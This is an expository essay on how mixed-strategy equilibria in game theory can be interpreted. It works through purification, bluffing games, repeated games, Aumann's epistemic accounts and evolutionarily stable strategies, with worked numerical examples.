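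Osborne and Rubinstein find it hard to accept that deliberate behaviour depends on irrelevant factors, since people usually give reasons for what they do. Harsanyi's Row has a reason to play Up, because Up is slightly better today. But when the disturbance is small, so is the advantage. When ε is 0.01, choosing the better action over the worse one gains Row at most about 0.005, and on average 0.0025, in a game worth about 0.9. The complaint that randomising isn't worth the effort applies equally to working out which side of the cutoff today's mood is on. Larger disturbances would give Row a stronger reason, but they would also move play away from the mixed equilibrium, as the table shows for ε = 0.5.

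The fragility objection is more serious. If a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in diet or in the price of eggs can change how often the manager takes each action, and so make other people's beliefs about the manager wrong. Suppose that in the 9-to-1 game, with ε at 0.1, Row's liking for Up grows by 0.02 in every case. If Row keeps using the old rule, Row now plays Up 75 per cent of the time instead of 55. A Column who notices should always play Right, Row should then always play Down, and the cycle of best responses starts again.

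Harsanyi's theorem partly resolves this problem. Once both players know about the change and have adjusted to it, Row plays Up with probability 0.545, as before, and Column plays Left with probability 0.093 instead of 0.095. The equilibrium frequencies are robust to changes in taste, but Row's rule has to change a lot to keep them stable, and the theorem does not explain how the players would find the new rule.

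The players would also need very accurate beliefs. At ε = 0.1, Row should always play Up if Column plays Left 10 per cent of the time or more, and always play Down if Column plays Left 9 per cent of the time or less. Row's choice varies with the private payoff only between those two frequencies. At ε = 0.01, the range narrows to between 9.9 and 10 per cent. Smaller disturbances bring the frequencies of play closer to the mixed equilibrium, but they require each player to know the other's frequencies more exactly.

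In some games a small error in belief can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose that two players each choose A or B, and both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Besides the two obvious equilibria, there is a mixed one in which each plays B with probability 2/3. If each player also gets a private bonus for A, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, then in the corresponding equilibrium each plays B about 68 per cent of the time without randomising. But if each expects the other to play B 70 per cent of the time, both play B for certain, and if each expects 65 per cent, each plays B only a quarter of the time. Purification gives almost every player a strict reason to act as the equilibrium prescribes as long as beliefs are right, but a slight mistake can move everyone's play away from that equilibrium.

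Osborne and Rubinstein also object that economists who use mixed equilibria seldom identify the factors that are supposed to determine behaviour. In a model of price competition, for instance, economists should specify what the firms base their prices on and show that this information is rich enough to produce the equilibrium. Harsanyi partly answers this, because nearly any private and continuous disturbance to payoffs can produce the equilibrium, and the economist need not know which one is present. But the economist does need a reason to think that the disturbances are independent. Competing firms buy from the same suppliers and hire in the same towns, so their costs tend to rise and fall together. In some coordination games, small disturbances that are highly correlated leave only one equilibrium, whereas independent ones would preserve them all.

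Naming the factor would also make purification testable, because anyone who could measure a could predict each of Row's choices, which would be impossible if Row were tossing a coin. Without a named factor, the account predicts little beyond the frequencies that the mixed equilibrium already gives. The omission also matters to Rubinstein because he regards game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. A model of someone's reasoning is seriously incomplete if it leaves out the consideration that settles the choice.

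If the same people keep playing, their private payoff differences must change from one meeting to the next, or their opponents will learn them. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* gives players a new private payoff disturbance in every period, and finds that strategies that remember only one period still cannot approximate a well-known class of mixed equilibria.

### A reason for the player to mix

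Zollman objects that purification, even when it succeeds, helps the modeller but does not justify mixing for Row. The modeller can write down a mixed strategy for Row without believing that Row tosses coins. Row's choices look random to an observer who cannot see Row's bonus, and the mixed strategy describes them well enough. But Row can play the best action every time and still be unpredictable, so Harsanyi has removed a reason to mix.

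Reny and Robson keep Harsanyi's method, but in their model a player's private information is the probability they assign to being found out, rather than a slight preference for one action. This brings deliberate randomising back into some games.

Their idea works in an unexpected way in the 9-to-1 game. Suppose Row thinks there is a 1% chance that Column will learn Row's odds, but not the result of the draw, and respond optimally. Otherwise, Column plays Left one time in ten.

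| Row's strategy | Payoff if the odds stay secret | Payoff if Column learns them | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 |
| Always Down | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 |
| Up with probability 1/10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Up with probability 1/2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.936 |

If Column learns that the odds are exactly even, Column is indifferent, and the last line assumes that Column then plays Left. If Row doubts this, Row can set the odds slightly below one half, which makes Left strictly better for Column and barely lowers Row's payoff. Either way, Row now strictly prefers a mixture very close to the equilibrium one over both pure strategies and the cautious maximin mixture.

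Unlike a player in matching pennies, Row would gain if the odds leaked out, just as Row would by announcing them. Column would also gain from a leak. A Column who plays Left one time in ten, or slightly more, gets about 0.9 if Row learns the odds and replies with Up, compared with 0.5 if the odds stay secret.

In this model, nobody wants to mix. In the game with A and B, a player whose strategy leaks out gets 2 by always playing A, 1 by always playing B, and less than 2 from any mixture. More suspicious players choose A, which pays more if their strategy leaks, and less suspicious ones choose B. If suspicions are spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which players whose suspicion is above about 7 per cent play A. A's frequency is then 31 per cent, close to the one-third in the mixed equilibrium. The only randomness in this case is the opponent's uncertainty about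 what a player will do, as in Harsanyi's account.

The two games differ in whether best replies form a cycle. In the 9-to-1 game they do, so a player with a definite plan could always be hurt if the opponent discovered it. Reny and Robson show that whenever the actions in an equilibrium contain such a cycle, their model involves some deliberate randomising. In other games, the opponent's uncertainty about the player's type can be enough to make play look random without any deliberate randomising.

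This gives Row the reason to mix that Zollman found missing, but only in two-player games, and only if Row thinks the other player might learn the odds without learning the result of the draw. In the 9-to-1 game, Harsanyi's Row never randomises and Reny and Robson's Row nearly always does, but both play Up about half the time, so we cannot distinguish the two accounts by how often people choose each action.

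## When can private information replace randomising altogether?

Harsanyi's players did not need to randomise only because he gave them private payoff differences that the original game lacked. Card players already have private information. In *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing* (1949), more than twenty years before Harsanyi's theorem, the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell worked out what this means for bluffing.

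### Bluffing without a coin

In Bellman and Blackwell's game, both cards are hidden and the bettor can choose between two sizes of bet. Zollman gives a simpler version. Two players each put $1 into the pot. The responder's card, a number y between 0 and 1, is face up. The bettor's card, x, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the bettor sees it. The bettor either bets $2 or checks, which means betting nothing. After a check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the responder can fold and lose the $1, or call by also putting in $2, in which case the higher card wins the pot.

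Suppose y is 0.8. A bettor with a card above 0.8 should always bet. A bet with a lower card is a bluff and wins only if the responder folds. If the bettor never bluffed, the responder would fold to every bet, and bluffing would become profitable. If the bettor bluffed with every low card, four bets in five would be bluffs, the responder would always call, and bluffing would lose money.

In equilibrium, a third of the bets are bluffs. Calling then wins $4 (the antes and the bettor's $2) one time in three and loses $2 two times in three, which averages zero, the same as folding if the ante counts as already spent. The bettor bets on every card above 0.8, which is 20 per cent of the time, and so needs to bluff another 10 per cent of the time. The bettor can bluff with probability 1/8 on each card below 0.8, or bluff on every card below 0.1 and check on every card from 0.1 to 0.8. The responder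 cannot see the card and faces the same odds either way, so the bettor does not need to randomise. Bluffing on any other set of cards below 0.8 with a total length of 0.1 works equally well.

Bellman and Blackwell had expected poker to require mixed strategies. In *On Games Involving Bluffing* (1950), they recalled their "considerable surprise" at finding games in which both players could use pure strategies. Zollman quotes their explanation that one "allows the game, which furnishes a random card, to do the bluffing".

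The responder in Zollman's version still has to randomise. A bettor with a low card loses $1 by checking. Bluffing wins $1 if the responder folds and loses $3 if the responder calls, so the two options are equally good only if the responder calls half the time. The responder can base the choice only on y, which everyone can see.

If the responder's card is hidden too, neither player needs to randomise. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve this game with the same antes and $2 bet. The bettor bets with cards below 1/9 or above 7/9 and checks in between. The responder calls with cards above 5/9. As before, a third of the bets are bluffs.

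The bettor now has a definite reason to bluff with the worst cards. This calculation leaves out the antes, which both players have already paid. Checking with card x wins the $2 pot with probability x, so it is worth $2x on average. Bluffing wins $2 when the responder folds, which happens 5/9 of the time, and loses $2 otherwise, so it is worth $2/9 on average. Bluffing beats checking only when x is below 1/9. In Zollman's version, every card below 0.8 was equally good for bluffing.

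Hidden cards let both players avoid randomising, but the responder, unlike the bettor, is still indifferent between calling and folding with two-thirds of the possible cards. Any card between 1/9 and 7/9 beats every bluff and loses to every other bet, so calling with 0.2 is worth exactly as much as calling with 0.7, and both are worth the same as folding. Any rule that calls with a third of these cards is therefore optimal against the bettor's equilibrium strategy. Calling with the highest of them is better only if the bettor makes a mistake. If the bettor bluffs with 0.4, for instance, a responder who calls with 0.7 wins and one who calls with 0.2 loses.

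### From cards to signals in general

Bellman and Blackwell showed that, under mild assumptions, pure strategies can approximate any mixed strategy as closely as desired in games of this kind. They could not show that a solution in pure strategies always exists.

As with Harsanyi's private bonuses, the card can replace the coin exactly only if its value varies continuously. Suppose that x could only be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and that y is still 0.8. Only 0.9 beats the responder, so the bettor needs to bluff half as often as they bet with 0.9. If the bettor always bluffs with one losing card, half the bets are bluffs and the responder always calls. If the bettor never bluffs, the responder always folds. The bettor therefore has to randomise, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to bluff when the card is 0.1.

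A distribution is atomless if no single value has a positive probability. Any set of values can then be divided into parts with any chosen shares of its probability. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has an atomless distribution, but a card drawn from the five-card deck does not, because each card has a positive probability.

In the poker example, the pure strategy only had to match how often the bettor bluffs. If payoffs depend on the signal in more complicated ways, it has to match several averages at once. Suppose the average value of the bluffing cards also mattered. Bluffing with probability 1/8 on every card below 0.8 gives an average of 0.4, and always bluffing on cards between 0.35 and 0.45 gives the same frequency and average. If the average squared value mattered too, the bettor could match all three figures by always bluffing in two bands, each 0.05 wide, centred near 0.17 and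 0.63.

In 1951 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, when the signal is atomless and the number of actions is finite, for any mixed strategy and any finite list of averages there is a pure strategy that reproduces those averages exactly. They applied the result to statistical decisions and to two-person zero-sum games, as Wang and Zhang (2010) recount in *Purification, Saturation and the Exact Law of Large Numbers*.

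Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal applied the idea to games with any finite number of players in 1982. In *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, they proved that a game with finitely many moves has a pure-strategy equilibrium if each player's private signal is atomless and independent of the other players' signals and payoffs. In 1985, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber extended this result to some games with related signals, provided the signals are independent once the common factor linking them is known.

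Balder (2007) explains in *Comments on purification in continuum games* that the usual method is to prove that a mixed equilibrium exists and then replace each player's mixture with a pure strategy that gives the same payoffs. The resulting pure strategy may not look sensible, so Athey (2001) used a different method to find equilibria in which bids rise with a bidder's private information.

### When one player's signal reveals something about another's

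Matching pennies shows why independence matters. In one version of the game, player 1 sees the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees the larger. Neither number affects the payoffs, and each has an atomless distribution. But the numbers are not independent, because player 1 knows that player 2's number is higher.

Suppose player 2 follows a pure strategy, showing heads for some values of y and tails for the rest. To player 1, y is equally likely to be anywhere between x and 1. If heads values fill more than half of that range, player 1 can win on average by showing heads, and if they fill less than half, by showing tails. Neither player can win on average in equilibrium, because the other could always break even by tossing a coin. Heads values must therefore fill exactly half of the range above x, whatever x is. This means they must also fill exactly half of every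 interval within the range, however short, such as the one from 0.30 to 0.31. No set of numbers can do this, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

But player 2 can come very close. Player 2 could divide the range from 0 to 1 into a thousand equal strips and show heads and tails in alternate strips. A player 1 who knew the whole pattern would then win about a tenth of a cent per round at $1 stakes.

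In *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983), Robert Aumann and four colleagues proved that a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that leaves everyone's expected payoffs almost unchanged, whatever strategies the others use. The players' signals need not be independent, but each player's signal must remain atomless even to someone who knows all the others' signals. Hosoya and Yu (2021) state this condition in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets*. The two numbers in matching pennies meet it, but it would fail if both players saw the same number.

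Purification is harder when players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices. In *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria*, Khan, Rath and Sun construct a two-person game in which each player picks a number between −1 and 1. The game meets all the other usual conditions but has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Exact purification in such games requires signals far richer than a number drawn from an interval, and Hosoya and Yu doubt that people receive such signals in practice. They prove that approximate purification still works, with pure strategies that use only finitely many actions.

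When players' signals are related, a game can lack even an approximate equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) cites results by Simon and Hellman on such games, which have finitely many actions and a continuous range of signals. Nash's theorem does not apply to them because a strategy must prescribe an action for each of infinitely many signals. Milgrom and Weber avoided the problem by assuming that any event with zero probability under independent signals also has zero probability under the actual signals. Two players who always see the same number from a continuous range violate this assumption, since two independent draws would match with probability zero.

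### The signal replaces the coin but not the motive

The signals in these theorems need not affect anyone's payoffs. In the 9-to-1 game, suppose each player privately knows how many steps they have walked that day. Row could play Up when their count is even, and Column could play Left when theirs ends in 7. These pure strategies produce exactly the equilibrium frequencies.

In *Purification and Independence*, Greinecker and Podczeck (2013) show that a player can carry out any mixed strategy as a fixed rule if they have private information that has an atomless distribution and is independent of the other players' private information. They call such information a "secret roulette wheel", a term they take from Aumann.

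Hosoya and Yu think that finding an equivalent pure strategy removes the problem of interpretation. It does answer the complaint that people rarely carry a randomising device and that a mediator could hardly ask the parties to a dispute to use one. It does not answer the indifference objection, because Row still has no reason to look at the step count or to act on it. Osborne and Rubinstein's objection to decisions that depend on breakfast also applies in full. Purification gives a player a motive only when the information bears on that player's payoffs, as it does for Harsanyi's Row and for the bettor in Ferguson and Ferguson's game.

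### Repeated games

People who meet repeatedly may use mixed strategies to reward and punish each other by just the right amount. Suppose that in each round two players can each pay 1 to give the other 3. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, because in a single round each does better by refusing, although both would gain if both helped. Suppose also that the rounds continue indefinitely and that each player values a payoff in the next round at two-thirds of the same payoff today.

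One strategy is to help with probability 0.9 if the other player helped in the last round, and with probability 0.4 if the other player refused. Against this strategy, refusing saves an opponent 1 now but lowers the chance of receiving 3 in the next round by 0.5, a loss worth 3 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 1 now. The opponent is therefore indifferent between helping and refusing in every round, whatever has happened before, so every strategy is a best reply, including this one. If both players use it, in the long run each helps 80 per cent of the time and earns an average of 1.6 a round.

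Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used this kind of indifference to solve a difficult problem in games where each player sees only a private, unreliable signal of what the other did. A player who wants to punish a refusal in such a game has to guess what the other player has seen and expects, but a player who is indifferent after every history does not need to guess.

In *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016), which builds on their strategy, the average payoff is 1 − (1 − p)x/(2p − 1), where mutual cooperation pays 1, x is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and p is the probability that a signal is correct. If x is 0.5, players whose signals are 90 per cent reliable earn about 0.94, and players whose signals are 60 per cent reliable earn nothing. The formula gives the highest average payoff of any equilibrium in which beliefs about the opponent's past do not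 matter.

V. Bhaskar, George Mailath and Stephen Morris proved in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2008) that strategies with one-round memory cannot reproduce these equilibria under private payoff shocks. The helping game shows why. Suppose the cost of helping varies slightly around 1 from round to round, and only the player deciding whether to help knows the exact figure. The other player's refusal in the last round does not change what helping costs today. It also does not change how the other player will behave from now on, because they respond only to what this player does. A player with a given cost therefore makes the same choice whether the other player helped or refused last time, except at the one cost that leaves them indifferent. Nobody then punishes a refusal, so both players refuse in every round, however small the shocks are.

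But if players can use the whole history of play, equilibria in which both actions always have positive probability do survive the shocks, as Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris proved. A player will help more often after help than after a refusal only if helping brings a slightly larger future reward after help. The other player must therefore remember what happened two rounds ago. That player also needs a reason to act on the memory, which requires someone to remember three rounds, and so on. Smaller shocks require smaller extra rewards, but players still need unlimited memory.

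In 2013 the same three economists proved a stronger result in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*. The result applies to games in which players move one at a time and at most one of them can remember the distant past, such as a game between a firm and a succession of customers. In these games, an equilibrium survives private payoff shocks only if behaviour depends solely on facts that still affect payoffs.

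If the next customer will not see the oldest event that a customer can see, that event cannot affect what happens later, so a customer with a strict preference ignores it. This effectively shortens everyone's memory by one step, and the same argument then applies to the next oldest event, until none are left. It matters that people move one at a time, because two people acting at the same moment could both respond to an old event, each because the other does.

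These results count against equilibria in which players mix in order to reward or punish. The punisher must respond to something that no longer affects their payoffs, and will do so only if indifferent, so the slightest private preference overrides the punishment. In theory, some of these equilibria survive if players have unlimited memory, but few people could track ever finer differences in an ever longer history. The argument does not apply to people who resent a refusal and enjoy retaliating, because their payoffs depend on the past, which gives them a reason to punish without being indifferent.

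Cooperation does not always need such delicate mixing. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in repeated games. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, find conditions under which a folk theorem holds even if every equilibrium must be strict by a fixed margin. Their players observe each other imperfectly and privately, as Ely and Välimäki's do, but can also talk to one another.

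### Surprises in games with several moves

Payoff shocks also test what players would do after moves that nobody expects. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, add a small independent shock to each player's payoff at every possible end of a game. If everyone sees all earlier moves, no payoffs tie and no player moves more than once, the only equilibrium that survives the shocks is the one found by backward induction, or solving the last move first and working back to the start.

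The result is less clear-cut in games where a player moves more than once. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. By backward induction, the first player should take at once. If the first player passes instead, the likely explanation is an unusually large private payoff from some later outcome, which may lead the same player to pass again. So the second player cannot assume that the first will take at the next opportunity, even if these payoff shocks are usually small. Some equilibria that survive the shocks therefore differ from backward induction in what they prescribe after an unexpected pass, but in all of them the first player still takes at once.

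Bhaskar and Stinchcombe also apply their test to a well-known signalling game. A newcomer, who is probably tough but may be weak, orders beer or quiche for breakfast. An observer then decides whether to pick a fight, which he wants to do only if the newcomer is weak. Tough newcomers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. In the usual version, the preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the newcomer and avoiding a fight is worth 2. In one equilibrium everyone orders beer, and in another everyone orders quiche because the observer would fight a beer drinker at least half the time.

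The beer equilibrium, but not the quiche equilibrium, survives shocks that have the same distribution at every outcome. If the observer is sure to fight anyone who orders beer, ordering it lowers a tough newcomer's payoff by 1 and a weak one's by 3. A tough newcomer therefore needs a much smaller private shock than a weak one to order beer, so an observer who sees an unexpected beer will usually do better not to fight.

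## Can a mixed equilibrium describe beliefs or populations instead of individuals?

Purification traces each choice to something private, such as a bonus or a card. The opponent cannot see it and can only estimate how likely each action is. Some game theorists have concluded that the theory needs only this estimate. They read the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as other people's beliefs about a player, who picks an action without randomising. An older account, which also does not require players to randomise, treats the probabilities as the shares of a large population that take each action.

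### Randomness as ignorance

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, found it hard to accept that serious people would settle important decisions by flipping a coin. In his version of matching pennies, each player knows which side they will show, and the probability of 1/2 describes the opponent's uncertainty about that choice.

Aumann's model lists possible states of the world, each of which specifies what every player does and knows. He assumes that the players have a common prior, which means they would assign the same probabilities to the states if they had the same information. He also assumes it is common knowledge that each player chooses the best action given what they know, which means everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He proves that the players' actions must then follow a correlated equilibrium.

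A mediator could draw a combination of actions from a distribution that all the players know, and privately tell each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. A mixed equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are drawn independently.

Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both go, each gets 0. A mediator picks with equal chances between both yielding, only the first going and only the second going, then tells each driver only their own move. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to go or yield, and expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from going. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5, more than the 4⅔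 they would average in the mixed equilibrium. Aumann's theorem doesn't require a mediator, because the drivers' private information can guide their choices in the same way.

In the 9-to-1 game, however, his two assumptions lead straight to the mixed equilibrium. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of Up and Left, Up and Right, Down and Left, and Down and Right. Row is willing to play Up when told to only if 9a is at least b, and Down only if d is at least 9c. Column is willing to play Left only if c is at least a, and Right only if b is at least d. This gives a chain:

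9a ≥ b ≥ d ≥ 9c ≥ 9a.

The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. Therefore a and c are 1/20, and b and d are 9/20. Up occurs half the time and Left a tenth of the time, independently of each other, although neither player has randomised.

Aumann himself thought mixed equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural" on this view. They require players to act as if each knew exactly what the others believed about them. In the junction example, by contrast, a driver who hears "go" is certain that the other will yield, while one who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to go or yield. A driver who hears "yield" cannot tell whether the other is certain or in doubt, and this uncertainty seems closer to ordinary life.

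### What the players must know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players have to know for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities they assign to the other players' actions. A player is rational if their action maximises expected payoff given their conjecture, and knows something if they assign it probability 1. They prove that in a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

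Suppose Column thinks Row might play Up. Column knows Row's payoffs and Row's conjecture about Column's play, and knows that Row plays only best replies. So Up must be a best reply to that conjecture, or Column would have ruled it out. The same goes for any other action Column thinks possible, and for every action Row thinks Column might take. Therefore each conjecture puts positive probability only on best replies to the other conjecture, which is the condition for a mixed equilibrium.

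Suppose Row thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of Left, and Column knows it. Up is then worth 1.8 to Row and Down 0.8, so Column must be certain that Row will play Up, and therefore plays Right. Row, who knows Column's conjecture, can work this out and can no longer believe that Left has a 20 per cent chance. The only conjectures consistent with this reasoning are the equilibrium ones, which give Left a 10 per cent chance and Up a 50 per cent chance.

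Here each player needs to know certain facts, but neither needs to know that the other knows them. Game theorists had often written that Nash equilibrium rests on common knowledge.

With three or more players, the players must also have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. One difficulty is that two players may disagree about a third. Another is that a player may think two opponents' actions are connected even though they choose separately. Aumann's example is a pair of people who went to the same business school. A third person who doesn't know what the school teaches may still expect the two to act alike.

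Aumann and Brandenburger show that players' beliefs can fail to form an equilibrium when one player thinks the others' choices are correlated. In their example, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, while Matt either takes a sure payoff of 2 or bets that their coins will match. The bet pays 3 if they match and nothing if they differ. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. However, Matt's information can lead him to think that each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails but that the two match three times in four. The bet is then worth 2.25, so he takes it. The players' beliefs about each individual do not form an equilibrium, even though they have a common prior, know one another's conjectures, and have common knowledge that they are rational. This could not happen if the conjectures were also common knowledge.

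Aumann and Brandenburger use the example of a woman buying a car to show how one person could come to know another's conjecture. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she has seen them, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger do not want to make too much of this story, which covers only dealings between members of well-studied groups. Their theorem identifies when beliefs are in equilibrium, but not how they get there.

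### Any pair of actions fits the equilibrium beliefs

Suppose that Row and Column hold the equilibrium beliefs in the 9-to-1 game. Each player's two actions are then equally good, so either player may choose either one, and all four outcomes are consistent with the theory. For example, Row may play Up and Column may play Left without either making a mistake, even though Row then gets 9 after expecting 0.9.

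Osborne and Rubinstein make this objection in their lecture notes. If an equilibrium consists only of beliefs, it predicts only that each player will choose some best reply to them. That reply can be any action in the equilibrium mixture, and sometimes an action outside it. The indifference objection no longer arises, since Row doesn't have to choose any particular mixture, but the theory no longer predicts what Row will do.

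One reply is that beliefs can be observed too. An experimenter can ask Row how likely Left is, and pay more for accurate answers. A Row who answers 30 per cent does not hold the equilibrium belief, and one who answers 5 per cent and then plays Up is not choosing a best reply. The account is therefore testable, but testing it provides little evidence about the frequencies that most users of mixed equilibrium want to predict.

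With a common prior, the theory again predicts how often outcomes should occur. Under Aumann's assumptions, Up and Left together must have probability 1/20 in the 9-to-1 game. A single meeting can still end in any of the four outcomes, but fewer than half of a thousand meetings between different pairs should end at Up and Left. This prediction depends on the common prior assumption, which Hédoin (2016) calls controversial in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. Aumann defends the assumption by arguing that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He accepts that tastes are personal but points out that we criticise people whose wishes influence their estimates.

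Without the assumption of a common prior, the theory rules out very little. Row can play Up and expect 9, certain that Column will play Left, while Column plays Left and expects 1, certain that Row will play Down. Each expects their best payoff in the game, and each can explain the choice they expect from the other as a reply to some further belief. Aumann shows that in any two-person game without weakly dominated actions, different priors allow both players to expect payoffs arbitrarily close to their maximum, even if one player's gain is the other's loss. He thought economists had avoided this kind of analysis because it was too inconclusive to use.

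Hendon and colleagues derive the equilibrium frequencies by modelling how people think before they act. Both players start from the same rough theory of what each will do. They work out the best replies to it, average these into the theory, and repeat, giving the existing theory more weight each time, a procedure called fictitious play. At some random step a player has to act, and plays the best reply to the current theory. In the 9-to-1 game, Up is the best reply at half of the steps in the long run, and Left at one step in ten. An observer who doesn't know when the players stopped thinking should therefore expect the equilibrium mixture.

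The procedure settles down in every two-by-two game, and any point where it settles is a Nash equilibrium. In 1964, however, Lloyd Shapley found a larger game in which it never settles. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth call their model "very specific and primitive". It relies on the convenient assumption that a player is equally likely to stop at any step, whereas a player who always stopped after the second step would be perfectly predictable.

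### Nash's population of players

Nash had offered another account, called "mass action", in his 1950 doctoral thesis. It appears in none of his other publications, and few game theorists knew of it until about the time of his Nobel prize. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces the main passages.

Nash imagines a population of participants for each position in the game, with one member of each population repeatedly drawn at random to play. The participants need not understand the game or reason in any complicated way, but they learn from experience how well each pure strategy does. If the share of each population using each strategy is stable, participants will use only strategies that are best replies to the current shares, so the shares form a Nash equilibrium.

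In the 9-to-1 game, half of the Rows could always play Up and the other half always Down, while one Column in ten always plays Left and the rest always play Right. A Row who plays Up gets a payoff of 9 in one meeting out of ten, and one who plays Down gets a payoff of 1 in nine meetings out of ten, so both average 0.9.

In the population account, no individual Row needs a reason to choose Up with probability 1/2, but something has to keep the share of Rows playing Up at one half. If that share rises to 60 per cent, Right becomes better than Left for Columns, so some of them switch to Right. The share of Columns playing Left then falls below 10 per cent, Down becomes better than Up for Rows, and Rows start to leave Up. The correction is delayed because Rows adjust only after Columns do. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that anyone who uses the population account should specify the forces at work.

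The economist Jörgen Weibull analysed such populations in the same Nobel seminar. If people tend to move towards strategies with above-average payoffs, including ones that nobody uses yet, the populations can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. If people only copy strategies already in use, a population in which everyone does the same thing can stay that way however low its payoffs. Even then, a state to which the populations return after a small disturbance must be a Nash equilibrium. These results don't show that the populations will ever come to rest.

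### Hawks and doves

Biologists arrived at the population account independently, because nobody supposes that animals toss coins. Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) defines an evolutionarily stable strategy, which he and George Price had introduced the year before. Roughly, once almost the whole population uses such a strategy, no rare mutant strategy can spread.

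A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and if u(s, m) is greater than u(m, m) for every other best reply m to s, where u(x, y) is the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. A mutant that does worse than s against s dies out. One that does equally well could spread by luck, so the second condition requires s to do better than the mutant when both meet the mutant. This condition always matters for a mixed strategy, because every action in the mix does equally well against it.

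Suppose two animals compete for food worth 2. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by 6. A dove backs down from a hawk and shares with another dove.

| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, which averages −2. If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk expects 2 − 4h and a dove expects 1 − h. The two payoffs are equal when h is 1/3, and everyone then averages 2/3. A population of doves would average 1, but a single hawk among them would get 2 from every contest.

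A population's share of hawks returns to one third if disturbed. When the share is h, playing hawk earns 1 − 3h more than playing dove, so hawks do better than doves below one third and worse above it. For the same reason, playing hawk with probability 1/3 does better against a mutant that plays hawk with probability h than the mutant does against itself. The difference is (1/3 − h)(1 − 3h), or 3(1/3 − h)², which is positive unless h = 1/3. Average payoffs are the same whether a third of the animals are hawks for life or each animal plays hawk one time in three.

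Mutants can sometimes invade a population at a mixed equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie gives both players a small amount, say 0.3. The only equilibrium is to play each action one-third of the time. A mutant that always plays rock averages 0.1 against this mixture, the same as the mixture does against itself. Against another such mutant it ties and gets 0.3, while the mixture averages 0.1 against the mutant. The mutant can therefore spread, and the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy.

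### When players can tell their roles apart

In the hawk-dove contest, the two animals are in identical positions. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that a mixed strategy is likely to be stable in such symmetric contests. But many conflicts are asymmetric because one party arrived first, is older, or is driving the car on the right.

Suppose each contest is between the owner of a territory and an intruder, each animal is owner half the time, and ownership does not affect the payoffs. A mutant plays hawk as owner and dove as intruder. Against the old mixture it averages 2/3, like everyone else. Against its own kind it gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1. The old mixture, facing these mutants, gets 4/3 as owner and −2/3 as intruder, an average of 1/3. The mutant therefore spreads. Once it has taken over, any animal that changed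 its behaviour in either role would lower its payoff, so the equilibrium is strict and no animal mixes.

Selten (1978) showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* that, in general, a mixed strategy is not evolutionarily stable when opponents always have different roles and can condition their behaviour on them. Suppose the residents of a population mix when they are owners, and a mutant always uses one of the actions in that mix as an owner but copies the residents as an intruder. The mutant does as well as the residents against other residents, because every action in the mix has the same payoff. It also does as well against other mutants, because owners meet only intruders, and mutant intruders behave like resident ones. Selection therefore does not remove the mutant, so the mixture is not evolutionarily stable. Geritz (2011) proves that any evolutionarily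 stable strategy that can depend on the role must be a strict equilibrium, and so must consist of pure strategies.

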